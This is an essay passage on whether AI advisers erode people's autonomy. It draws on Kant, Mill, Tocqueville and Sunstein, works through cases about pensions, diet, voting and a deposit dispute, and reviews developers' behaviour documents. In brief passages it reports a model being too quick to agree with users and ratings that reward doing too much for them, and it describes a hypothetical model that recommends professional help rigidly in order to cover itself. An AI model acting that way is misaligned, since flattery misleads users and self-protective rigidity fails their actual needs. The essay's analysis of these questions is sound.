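Her consent does not justify the guidance, because consenting is what makes her minority self-imposed. Her freedom to leave does not justify it either, since Kant's minors could also have left if they had been less comfortable and less afraid. Kant allowed people to postpone their enlightenment for a while, but he thought that anyone who gave it up permanently, for himself or his descendants, would "trample upon the sacred rights of man". He was discussing a church council that might swear to keep one doctrine for ever, and he held that such a contract would be void even if parliaments confirmed it.

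The first premise is too strong if it covers everything a person could work out for herself. People who follow a dietician's plan are not usually neglecting a duty, and *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, calls Kant's view of such experts "too drastic". The chapter finds a narrower position in his other writings, where he accepts other people's word on matters of fact, such as whether a great man has died, but not on what is right. A layman could not leave a moral decision to a clergyman, because the clergyman could not take over the responsibility for it.

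Kant noticed that some people obey the formulas of holy men partly to have someone else to blame. People can use an AI adviser the same way. A woman who doesn't want to lend her brother money can tell him that her AI adviser recommended against it instead of admitting her own reluctance.

On this narrower reading, Kant allows people to take plenty of advice. He wanted them to consider how a question looks from everyone else's position, which they can hardly do without hearing other opinions. He also allowed them to use a ready-made formula if they had first thought it through. So a woman who works out what she owes her parents and then has an AI agent send them money every month is not a minor in Kant's sense.

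### Mill's exercise argument

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), worried more about custom than about guardians. In chapter 3 he gives three reasons not to follow a custom merely because it is customary. The people who established it may have had too little experience or misread what they had. It may suit most people but not a particular person. And even if the custom is good and suits him, he develops none of his abilities by following it blindly.

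Good personalised advice largely disposes of the first two reasons. Mill points out that a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he doubts that it is easier to fit a man with a life. An adviser that knows its user well offers something like a life made to measure. It doesn't dispose of the third reason, which is the exercise argument:

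1. People develop judgement only by making choices themselves.
2. Someone who does what an adviser recommends, simply because the adviser recommends it, does not make the choice herself.
3. Developed judgement is part of a good life, and not just a way of getting other good things.
4. So a person who always follows good advice in this way misses part of a good life, however well the rest of it goes.

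Mill considered almost exactly this case. He accepted that someone might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using any judgement, but asked what such a person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He then imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thought replacing the men and women of his day with these machines would be a considerable loss, although he called those people "starved specimens" of what human nature could produce.

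The example of the machines proves less than the example of the guided man. Replacing people with machines is a loss because the people are gone, whatever one thinks about the value of judgement, whereas a woman who lets a machine choose her insurance is still there to enjoy her life.

The experiments with students and programmers give the first premise some support, but they also suggest that people can learn from help if they ask for explanations. Whether the second premise holds depends on how the person uses the advice. Mill wrote that choosing takes observation, foresight, the energy to gather material, discrimination to decide and firmness to stick to the decision. An adviser might observe, foresee and gather material, and leave the user to decide and stick to the decision. Mill would have approved, because he thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and he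 praised the average man for being able to follow wiser people "with his eyes open".

Even if all the premises are true, they don't justify banning the adviser or forcing people to choose for themselves. Mill wrote the chapter to defend people's freedom to act on their own opinions at their own risk. His argument gives a woman a reason to make more of her own choices, and gives her friends a reason to encourage her. Kant's argument is harsher because it implies that she is doing something wrong.

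### The good despot

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacks a saying he had often heard, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if one could only be sure of a good despot. For the sake of argument, he grants the despot good laws, fair courts, light taxes and the best officials. He remarks that such a ruler would have to be "all-seeing", with only 24 hours a day to supervise everything. An AI system that can talk to millions of people at once is much less limited in this way, but Mill says his argument doesn't depend on the limit:

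1. Most people take the trouble to think about practical matters only if their thinking can have some effect.
2. Under a good despot, what they think has no effect on public affairs.
3. So they stop thinking about public affairs, and in time they stop caring about them.
4. The main element of good government is the improvement of the people themselves.
5. So even a perfectly good despot governs badly.

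Consent doesn't answer Mill's objection to good despotism, because he already assumes that the people agree to "this abdication of their own energies" and that the despotism has shaped the minds with which they agree. He considers a good despotism worse than a bad one in any fairly advanced country, because it weakens people's energies more. He argues that the Romans might have rebelled against the emperor Tiberius if they hadn't already spent nearly two generations under Augustus's mild rule. But this is a single case, and their failure to rebel has many other possible causes. Mill's other evidence, that "Oriental" peoples had stagnated, owes more to the prejudices of his time than to history.

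Unlike a despot's subjects, people can legally ignore an AI adviser, but they may still have little reason to think for themselves. Suppose that the adviser is nearly always right. If a user thinks a question through and agrees with it, her effort hasn't changed her decision. If she disagrees and acts on her own view, she will usually do worse. Lacking the power to use their judgement could make Mill's subjects stop bothering to think, and having no need to use hers could have the same effect on her. The third premise is therefore plausible for AI advisers too, though it remains a prediction.

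A good despot and an AI adviser deprive people of different kinds of practice. Mill expected a good despot's subjects to keep some practical ability because every family would still have to manage its own business. People most often bring that private business to an AI adviser, but they remain free to run the town council. A person would have to live under a despot and rely on an AI adviser to lose practice in both private and public affairs, unless, as Tocqueville believed, people who cannot manage small matters soon become unfit for large ones.

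### Is following advice obedience?

Tocqueville objected to an elected guardian because he cared less about who the master was than about the obedience. Tocqueville had already made the same complaint about public opinion in Book One, where he refuses to accept a yoke more readily because it comes from "the arms of a million of men". Applied to AI advisers, the argument would be:

1. It is degrading for an adult to live in obedience, whoever she obeys and whatever she gains by it.
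2. Someone who always follows an adviser lives in obedience.
3. So her life is degrading, even if she chose the adviser and benefits from it.

The second premise is doubtful. To obey is to do something because another person tells you to and claims the right to tell you. A traveller who follows a map to the station isn't obeying the map, and she would ignore it if she saw that the road had flooded. Tocqueville's objection does cover people who obey willingly, because the French has only *l'obéissance*. Henry Reeve's translation has "extorted obedience", which seems to exclude advice altogether, but Reeve added the word "extorted".

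Advice can become something close to a command if a person would follow it whatever it was, or feels that she needs the adviser's permission to do anything else. Other people's actions can have the same effect. If a health insurer charges customers more for ignoring an adviser's diet, the diet has become close to an order, even though the adviser's words have not changed.

In his essay, Kant argued that an army officer must carry out his orders on duty but must also be free to publish his criticisms of the army. Such an officer still thinks for himself while obeying, whereas a person who accepts every recommendation without considering it has stopped thinking for herself, even though she obeys nobody. Tocqueville's objection to obedience therefore doesn't apply to most advice. His fear that people will lose the use of their faculties does apply, and whether it is justified depends on Mill's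 argument that faculties need exercise.

### Choosing not to choose

Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, argues that people who dislike paternalism should also dislike being made to choose. *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, a longer paper of the same year, opens with a taxi driver who asks a passenger which route to take to the airport. Many passengers hate the question because they are paying the driver to know. Sunstein calls it a kind of mental tax. As in his Oxford seminar, he concludes that an institution is paternalistic if it imposes this tax on people for their own good.

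Sunstein invents three people to show how ordinary the wish to delegate is. Jones doubts that he can pick a good retirement plan and would rather have a specialist choose one. Smith is very busy and wants to keep her attention for what matters most to her. Winston simply decides to delegate, and Sunstein suggests that refusing to let him could insult his dignity.

Sunstein uses Mill's own words to defend Jones. Mill held that outsiders should leave a person alone because he knows his own circumstances far better than they do, so presumably Jones also knows best when he says he is bad at pensions. Mill could agree that Jones should be free to delegate and still think he loses something by delegating. Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to a friend who tells Jones he ought to learn about pensions but doesn't force him to.

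Sunstein also does not claim that requiring people to choose is always wrong. He accepts that present bias can lead people to delegate by mistake, since choosing takes effort today and the benefits of learning come later. But he argues that people also tend to be overconfident, so someone who admits a choice is beyond her may be especially likely to be right.

The reply works better for one decision than for a habit. Jones can know that he would choose a worse plan than the specialist this year without knowing how twenty years of delegating will affect him. Sunstein also allows that, mistakes aside, a choice not to choose may amount to "some kind of alienation of freedom". He doesn't say when it would. Delegating one pension decision probably wouldn't, but delegating every decision for life is a much stronger case.

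### Nobody can examine everything

Tocqueville gives one of the best replies to his own fear. In Book One, chapter 2 of the 1840 part, he writes that a man who had to prove every truth he uses in a day would never finish. Even the greatest philosopher believes "a million of things on the faith of other people". He thinks this is desirable as well as unavoidable, because someone who looked into everything could give each question only a little time and would understand none of them thoroughly. He argues that societies also need beliefs taken on trust, because people who share no ideas cannot act together.

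Tocqueville thinks some intellectual authority will always exist, and that people can only ask where it lies and how far it extends. He admits that anyone who takes an opinion on trust enslaves his mind to that extent, but he calls this "a salutary servitude which allows him to make a good use of freedom". In the same chapter, he warns that public opinion in a democracy may leave too little room for private judgement.

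Tocqueville's argument justifies accepting many opinions without discussion only if a person does so in order to study a smaller number properly. A surgeon who lets an adviser plan her meals and spends the time on a difficult operation meets this condition. Someone who hands over her meals, then her savings, then her opinions, and studies nothing in the time she saves is still free to do so, but she can't defend it with Tocqueville's argument.

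A less friendly reply is that self-reliance appeals most to people who never had to practise much of it. Kant had a manservant for about forty years, and Tocqueville came from a noble family with a château. *Kant on Enlightenment* retells a story from Kant's lectures on anthropology in which a servant screams to a scholar that one of the rooms is on fire. The scholar, deep in his books, answers that such things are his wife's concern. Kant meant the story as a criticism of the scholar, but it also shows how much the scholar relied on other people's work to be free to think for himself.

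In lectures at Harvard, the economist Esther Duflo argued that the rich benefit from a paternalism that gives them clean water and immunisation without their having to ask (Harvard Gazette, 2012). Robin (2014), in *Why Aren't the Poor More Responsible?*, quotes her as saying that people have less to be responsible for as they get richer, because others make many decisions for them. In her account, rich people can do nothing and stay on the right track, but most poor people can't.

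Duflo's examples are a problem for the exercise argument if it covers every choice. A mother who must decide each day whether the water is safe gets plenty of practice in judgement, but that doesn't make her situation a good one. Duflo thinks making such things more or less automatic gives people freedom.

But an ideal isn't false just because comfortable people held it. One could instead conclude that everyone should have the help that Kant had, and AI advisers could provide much of it cheaply. Clean tap water leaves a family free to decide how to spend the day, and an adviser that also plans the day takes away some of that freedom.

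### Her pension, her diet and her vote

Suppose Nora lets an AI adviser pick her pension, her diet and her vote. The advice is good in each case, and she can stop whenever she likes.

The guidance on her pension is the easiest to defend, because part of the choice is arithmetic. If two funds both earn 5% a year before charges, £10,000 grows to about £40,800 in thirty years with an annual charge of 0.2%, but only to about £30,600 with a charge of 1.2%. Working this out alone doesn't make anyone more fully herself. Kant accepted other people's word on matters of fact like this, and most people choose a pension too rarely to learn much from practice.

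But Nora still has to tell the adviser when she hopes to stop working, how much risk she can bear and whether she minds owning shares in tobacco companies. If it guesses these from her spending, it has started making these decisions for her as well. Its guesses might be accurate, and she might be happy with the plan, but she would not have considered whether she wanted a longer retirement or more money now.

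Diet is one of Kant's own examples. A physician knows more than Nora about what salt does to her blood pressure, so it makes sense for her to listen. She can also tell within a week whether the diet leaves her hungry or miserable, and she still has to supply what Mill called the firmness to keep to it. But she eats several times a day, often with other people, so diet is the sort of small matter Tocqueville thought most dangerous to hand over.

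Nora's diet isn't purely a medical matter either, because she may be willing to risk a slightly shorter life for her grandmother's cooking. She can accept on trust the adviser's advice to stop eating meat for her heart, but Kant would say that she has to make up her own mind about whether killing animals is wrong.

The vote is different because Nora uses it to exercise power over other people. Suppose a juror in a criminal trial gave whatever verdict a brilliant lawyer outside the courtroom recommended. The verdict might be right, and the juror might be grateful, but the defendant could reasonably object that the juror had not judged the case himself. Nora's neighbours could make a similar complaint, and her own consent does not answer it. Their complaint is weaker than the defendant's, since one vote rarely decides anything and many people already vote as a party, a union or a relative suggests.

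Even good advice can also make collective decisions worse when everyone follows the same adviser. Suppose that one of two candidates would be better for everyone, and that each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of picking the better one. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose they all follow the same adviser, which is right 90% of the time. Each voter is more likely to choose the better candidate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time, because whenever the adviser is wrong, all the voters are wrong too.

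Real voters are far from independent, and real elections seldom have a candidate who is better for everyone. The example still shows that guidance can benefit each person who follows it and leave the group worse off. Sunstein mentions voting as a case where the law requires people to choose because of a collective action problem, which is the general kind of problem in this example. He points out that people cannot delegate the right to vote. Nora follows that rule by marking the ballot herself, but she has left the judging to someone else.

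### Where the sides part

If judgement matters only for its results, nothing is wrong with Nora's pension or diet as long as the advice stays good. She might keep up some skill in case the adviser fails, but if the adviser were perfectly reliable, she wouldn't need to. If judgement is valuable in itself, she loses something however reliable the adviser is.

Two women might have the same job, the same friends and equally happy marriages, though one worked out for herself how she wanted to live and the other followed excellent advice at every step. If judgement matters only for the results it brings, their lives are equally good. Mill would think the first woman's life was better, and many parents would probably prefer it for their daughter.

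That preference is weak evidence for Mill's view. In ordinary life, people with poor judgement get into trouble, so parents may simply find it hard to believe in an adviser that never fails.

McCord has a different reason for thinking that judgement is valuable in itself. In his talk *Tool or Tyrant*, he argues that the best things in life are activities that use our own abilities, and that no technology can do them for us. Someone who loves swimming gains nothing by sending a stronger swimmer in her place. If deciding how to live is an activity of this kind, Nora misses out on it as soon as she delegates, even if her abilities never decline.

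But in the same talk, McCord extends the idea even to automatic toilet flushers, which he says remove "the tiniest act of virtue". Nobody could live by a rule that treated every such loss as serious, so his argument needs a way to tell which activities are worth keeping.

Sunstein also sees some value in people using their own judgement. In an earlier paper, *Choosing Not to Choose*, he says that whether to delegate depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes, but he also mentions the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences and values. He and Mill therefore disagree mainly about how much that value matters. Kant would not weigh it against other benefits at all, at least on moral questions, because he thought people had no right to give up their judgement there permanently, whatever they gained.

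They would also disagree about which choices Nora must make to remain the author of her life. In *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar*, Kim describes Koralus's hope that AI can leave people "authors of their own choices". A novelist can hire a researcher, accept an editor's cuts and let a publisher choose the cover, and the novel is still hers. But if a ghostwriter decides what it is about, she hasn't written it, even if she fully consents and the book is better as a result.

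By that standard, Nora should decide for herself what she wants in her life and how she ought to treat other people, but she may leave much of the rest to others. She also has to judge from time to time whether to keep the adviser, because her freedom to leave has no effect unless she considers using it.

But Koralus argues that people often discover what they want by making choices that seem to be only about means. Nora might learn how much she values her work only when she sees what she would give up by retiring at 60. If the adviser hides every such trade-off to save her trouble, she may keep the right to set her own aims without ever finding out what they are. She doesn't need to compare every fund or plan every meal, but she probably needs to struggle with some choices of each kind.

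## Can an AI adviser leave people more independent?

Tocqueville's contrast between a parent and a tutelary power offers a way to judge an AI adviser. Both look after people, but only the parent aims to prepare them to manage without help. A company's aims are hard to observe when it has thousands of employees and several motives. It is easier to find out what its users can do on their own.

A researcher could test a group of people without AI, give a random half of them an adviser for six months, and then test everyone without AI again. Suppose the test covers ordinary disputes, such as a wrong phone bill, and both halves start at 40 out of 100. After six months, the adviser's users score 85 with its help, which mostly reflects the adviser's quality. Without it, they score 44, while the half who never had an adviser score 50. The users have learned something, but probably less than they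 would have learned without the adviser.

If the two unaided scores were reversed, the adviser would pass Tocqueville's test. If they were equal, the adviser would leave people neither more nor less able to manage without it, and they could use it to save time.

The second test should include a kind of dispute the adviser never helped with, in case people have only memorised its letters. It should also include a problem that nobody points out, because Tocqueville worried about the undertakings people never begin. The researcher could give everyone a bill with an overcharge and see who objects.

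The two colonoscopy studies, in Poland and Norway, partly followed this design, since both compared doctors' unaided work before and after they started using AI. But those doctors had been trained in a skill with a clear measure of success and knew they were responsible for maintaining it, whereas people aren't trained to be tenants or customers.

The test will also get harder to run. In *Greatness and the Machine*, a lecture published by the Cosmos Institute, McCord points out that the people who now use AI best learned to read, argue and judge before they had it. In twenty years, researchers may struggle to find a comparison group of adults who grew up without an AI adviser.

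### One request, three answers

Suppose Owen moves out of a rented flat and his landlord keeps £600 of the deposit, £200 for cleaning and £400 for repainting a wall. Owen thinks this is unfair and asks an AI adviser for help. The adviser could respond in three ways.

| | The AI handles it | The AI recommends | The AI coaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Writes to the landlord, files a complaint and reports the result | Tells Owen to dispute the repainting but pay for the cleaning, explains why, and drafts a letter | Asks what the wall looked like when he moved in, explains the rule on ordinary wear, and comments on his draft |
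| What Owen does | Forwards the tenancy agreement and agrees | Decides whether to take the advice, then sends the letter | Finds the evidence, works out his case and writes the letter |
| His time | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| What he could do alone next time | Remember that complaining can work | Reuse the argument, if he read it | Build a case, having done it once |

All three could recover the same £400. The difference would show up later, for instance when Owen's sister has a dispute with her own landlord and asks him what to do.

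The recommendation is the hardest of the three to assess. Owen might read the reasons, disagree about the cleaning and change the letter, or he might send it without reading past the first line. In Anthropic's trial with programmers, a few who asked about the code AI had written for them seemed to learn more from it. An adviser could easily encourage the same habit by putting its reasons before its draft.

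Coaching has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. If Owen has a new baby and the deadline is tomorrow, he may give up halfway and lose the £400. He may also never rent again, and so have no further use for the skill. Nor will coaching save him time later. Even with practice, he would need more than five minutes to write a good letter, so handing the job to an agent will always be quicker if one is available. The 85 extra minutes make sense only if he values the ability itself, or expects to need it when the adviser is unavailable, mistaken or working for someone else.

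### What developers ask of their models

Google DeepMind researchers Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that people's relationships with AI assistants should preserve their autonomy and not rest on material dependence. AI companies have since written similar aims into the documents that describe how their models should behave.

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of its intended character. The constitution tells Claude not to encourage people to rely on it too much when this isn't in their real interest, but accepts any reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, unless she has said she wants to get better at programming. The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's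 right to make decisions about their own lives, and describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

By this standard, Claude could handle Owen's dispute without teaching him how, since he wants his money back and hasn't asked to learn anything. If Owen mentioned that this was the third landlord to keep his deposit, Claude might reasonably offer to show him how to argue the next dispute himself.

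But Owen could endorse every request on reflection and still not endorse how much he has handed over. This month he leaves the deposit to the adviser, next month an insurance claim, and then a complaint to his daughter's school. Each time he is busy and has a good reason. Tocqueville described citizens who treated their government similarly, each favouring limits in general but asking for one exception. A rule applied to one request at a time will miss this pattern, but an adviser that remembers past conversations could notice it.

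OpenAI revised its *Model Spec*, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI uses this term to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This meaning is closer to what McCord calls autonomy than to what he calls agency. It is also more ambitious than helping users make their own best decisions, the aim in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* from February 2025, because an adviser can help someone with a decision without making them better at the next one.

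The new *Model Spec* also addresses the problem of the hypothetical unbiased chooser. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. The example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This counts against Sunstein's idea of letting AI predict how much each buyer would want to be shown. The same rule would also stop an adviser from withholding Owen's letter because it had concluded that he would be glad of the practice.

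Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases. The angry email seems open to that criticism, since almost everyone has regretted sending one. Owen's dispute is harder, because after thinking about it he could want either the quick answer or the slow one.

OpenAI has a stronger rule that comes nearer to Tocqueville's fears about citizens. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company promised not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left these red lines unchanged. They seem aimed at deliberate misuse, such as a government flooding voters with propaganda. Participation also erodes when people stop going to meetings because an assistant has made them unnecessary, even though nobody used the model for that purpose.

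Microsoft's 37-page draft code, published in September 2026, instead emphasizes keeping humans in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. Such control doesn't guarantee users' independence. Microsoft's engineers might be able to stop a model at any moment even if millions of its users couldn't write a letter without it.

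### Do the models comply?

Askell and colleagues admit that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. OpenAI made a similar admission about its 2025 *Model Spec* and repeated it for the new one, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters report. OpenAI added that it was exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles.

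Claude's constitution of January 2026 tells it not to be sycophantic, but Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that in the spring of that year Claude was still too quick to agree with users, especially about relationships.

Developers and outsiders have also built tests for this purpose. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its *Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (2025) audits models from several companies against their own developers' published rules. In its main analysis, the same model produces the answers and judges them. A bad result is especially damaging because the model has failed by its own reading of the rules, but a good result proves less, since a model that misunderstands a rule may make the same mistake when judging. So it helps that *SpecEval* also tries judges from other companies.

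These tests score what the model writes, so a model could pass all of them while its users became less capable. A patient, respectful reply that explains everything would get high marks even if the user skipped to the last line. Gabriel and colleagues called this an evaluation gap in 2024, arguing that researchers concentrated on models and needed new methods for studying the people who use them. The before-and-after test is one such method. A company that claims to strengthen people's ability to choose is making a claim about people, so it should be willing to run that test.

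Developers already have some of what they would need. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) links to a feature introduced in July 2026 that lets people reflect on how they use Claude. From a record of past requests, Owen could learn that he had handed over eleven disputes in a year, but not whether he could still handle the next one himself.

### Putting the resistance back

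McCord wants the people who build AI to "return resistance at the point where it can strengthen the user", with tools that give people back the initiative. He doesn't expect much from regulation, because he thinks no statute can restore a habit of self-government that people have lost. He also doubts the remedy he associates with the eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu, which is to divide power among several companies or branches of government. He thinks this wouldn't address the danger, because soft despotism isn't concentrated in one place.

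In Owen's case, the adviser might ask what he thinks is unfair before it gives its own view. He could answer in a sentence. If he wrote that the wall was already marked when he moved in, he would have found the main argument himself, and the adviser could then add the rule that supports it. Three extra confirmation screens would also slow him down, but they would teach him nothing. McCord's proposal depends on distinguishing these kinds of resistance, but he gives no general method for doing so.

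The Turkish and Harvard trials of AI tutors suggest that resistance helps when it leaves the learner to do the part of the work that teaches the skill. But these students had come to learn and had an exam or a course ahead of them. Owen wanted £400, and someone who doesn't want to learn may just type "I don't know" until the AI writes the letter.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to which design works. The Turkish students overestimated how much they had learned from both the guarded tutor and the ordinary assistant, so a company that compared the two tools by asking students would have overrated both.

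McCord compares this resistance to Tocqueville's forms, such as the jury's deliberation. But a jury's forms bind everybody, including the judge and the richer party. Tocqueville's schools of liberty taught people partly because they were hard to avoid. Owen can turn a coaching mode off, or open a rival's app without one. The people who leave it on will mostly be those who already like to think things through, whom McCord expects to be the least at risk.

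### Who would choose the harder version?

A reader who commented on McCord's lecture asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would ever build a switch for "cognitive friction". The reader noted that anyone can already get a similar effect by telling a model to hold back, but thought promoting such a switch would work against the user convenience that drives growth.

The developers' documents give this objection some support. In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI gives the companies that build on its models wide freedom, and trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market". An app that made its users do more of the work would be less competitive too. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission. Since users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a higher potential for disempowerment,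 a company that trains on ratings may teach its models to do too much for users.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want to follow that incentive and intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that does them no good. This promise about motives would be easier to trust with published results from a before-and-after test. It is also fairly compatible with a tutelary adviser, since an agent that settles Owen's dispute in five minutes takes very little of his time and obviously benefits him.

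People pay for lessons that take effort when they want to learn a skill, such as driving. Some organisations also have reasons to pay to have others coached. A hospital needs surgeons who can finish an operation when the software fails, and a school needs students who can take exams without help. There is probably a market for AI advisers that teach, but it will mostly cover abilities that people or organisations already know they need. Few people would buy lessons in running their own lives, least of all those who have always delegated their decisions and feel that things are going well.

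Added friction can also be paternalistic. If an adviser makes Owen write his own letter for the sake of his character, it is practicing what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism, and taking 90 minutes of his time. The objection is much weaker if Owen can say "just do it" and the adviser complies. Coaching would then be a default that he can easily decline, which makes it a nudge by Sunstein's own definition. McCord's remedy for Choice Engines may therefore work best as a nudge, though he could reply that this one is meant to be temporary.

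Someone has to decide whether an AI adviser coaches people or handles tasks for them by default. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* considers a user who asks for code without saying whether they want an explanation or just something that runs. The model has to choose one, and most people will probably accept whichever they get. Both defaults steer people, so steering isn't an objection to coaching in particular.

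A fixed rule would be a bad way to decide how much an AI should coach people. Askell and colleagues explain why they prefer judgement to strict rules with the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their feelings, even when this is no use to the person. Such a model might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. A model trained to make everyone try a task themselves first, including a tenant with a deadline in an hour, could learn something similar. This is a guess, but it suggests that coaching should depend on the person's situation.

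One way to avoid this problem is to ask people about their habits as well as their immediate request. Owen might tell his adviser once a year that he wants to stay able to manage money and argue his own case, but never wants to think about train tickets again. The adviser would then coach him on the first two and handle the third. Owen would have thought about the arrangement and endorsed it himself, so the adviser wouldn't need to predict what he would endorse on reflection, and he could still change his mind. This works better for adults with some experience than for teenagers, because a person who has never managed money might not know to ask for coaching in it.

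### Which abilities, and who decides?

An AI adviser that coaches people has to choose what to teach them. Owen's adviser might teach him to collect photographs and quote the rules, which would make him better at complaining on his own. It might instead teach him to find out how the landlord treats other tenants. Either lesson would raise his score on some test of independence, but each would make him a different kind of citizen.

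Chris Pang, the other winner of the Cosmos Institute's essay contest, thinks this power could exceed anything that past dictators had. Personal tutors shape their students deeply, but they are scarce, and the standard lessons that reach everybody don't fit anyone very well. An AI tutor could reach everybody and still adapt to each student, and Pang imagines every citizen with a "customized cult leader". He asks whether anyone can design AI educators that strengthen a student's judgement without imposing a fixed set of values. He believes the question is partly scientific, because dependence and indoctrination have observable effects.

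The before-and-after test could detect dependence, but someone has to choose which abilities it measures. If a company measures its users' ability to write complaints, it will build advisers that teach people to write them. McCord accepts that a builder can't tell people what their lives are for, but a builder who decides where to put resistance has decided which abilities are worth some trouble, which is a judgement about how to live.

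Schools face the same problem, and most countries deal with it by arguing about the curriculum in public. AI companies have taken small steps in that direction: OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec* and invites comments, and Microsoft put Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* out for public consultation. But the companies still make the decisions, whereas parents can vote out a school board. Builders would lose some of this power if users could choose which abilities to keep, or if other groups offered their own AI coaches. A tenants' union, for example, could write instructions for an AI model to teach its members to bargain together.

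### Other tenants of the same landlord

Suppose the landlord owns forty flats and keeps part of every deposit. If each tenant's agent settles the dispute privately, most tenants may get some money back, but the landlord can keep making deductions because some tenants always fail to object. The tenants also don't learn that the landlord does this to all of them. A coach that taught each tenant to argue alone would make them all more capable, but it wouldn't solve either problem.

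In Tocqueville's day, newspapers helped people in this position find each other. *The Semantic Press* by michael-dean-k, another entry in the Cosmos Institute's contest, proposes an AI system that would do the same for people who are reluctant to publish. A citizen writes privately, as if in a journal. Software turns the text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The public sees only encrypted numbers. When someone else writes a similar text, the system invites both writers to contact each other.

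The proposal is meant to solve two problems. People censor themselves because they fear getting no response or their acquaintances' disapproval, and those who publish depend on algorithms that determine who reads them. The essay cites a rule of thumb that 90% of people online only read, 9% comment and 1% write. Many of the 90% now write every day to a chatbot, where no fellow citizen will see what they write.

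Privacy is the main weakness, because numbers precise enough to match like-minded people must reveal a good deal about what each person wrote, and whoever runs the system would have a record of who thinks what. The newspapers Tocqueville described had no such record of their readers' private opinions. The matching could also bring together only people who agree, whereas a township made neighbours deal with each other whether they agreed or not. This second problem may be smaller than it seems, because texts on the same subject often get similar numbers even when they take opposite sides. The system could therefore match supporters of a new road with its opponents.

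A simpler way for an AI adviser to help the forty tenants would be to ask Owen, before filing his complaint, whether his neighbours had lost money too, and suggest that he knock on a few doors. If several tenants had consulted the same adviser, the company running it could also offer to introduce those who agreed. That would reverse the effect Tocqueville feared, in which people forget that they could act together.

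Software that finds a group's members could also end up running the group. It could write the agenda, draft the demands and settle disagreements before anyone had met, as the mediation system tested in Britain partly did. Snow's chess club would still need people to play, but a tenants' group could become little more than forty people who each approve a message on their phones. A researcher could apply the before-and-after test to groups as well as individuals, by taking the AI away after a year and checking whether the tenants still met and whether any of them had started something else.
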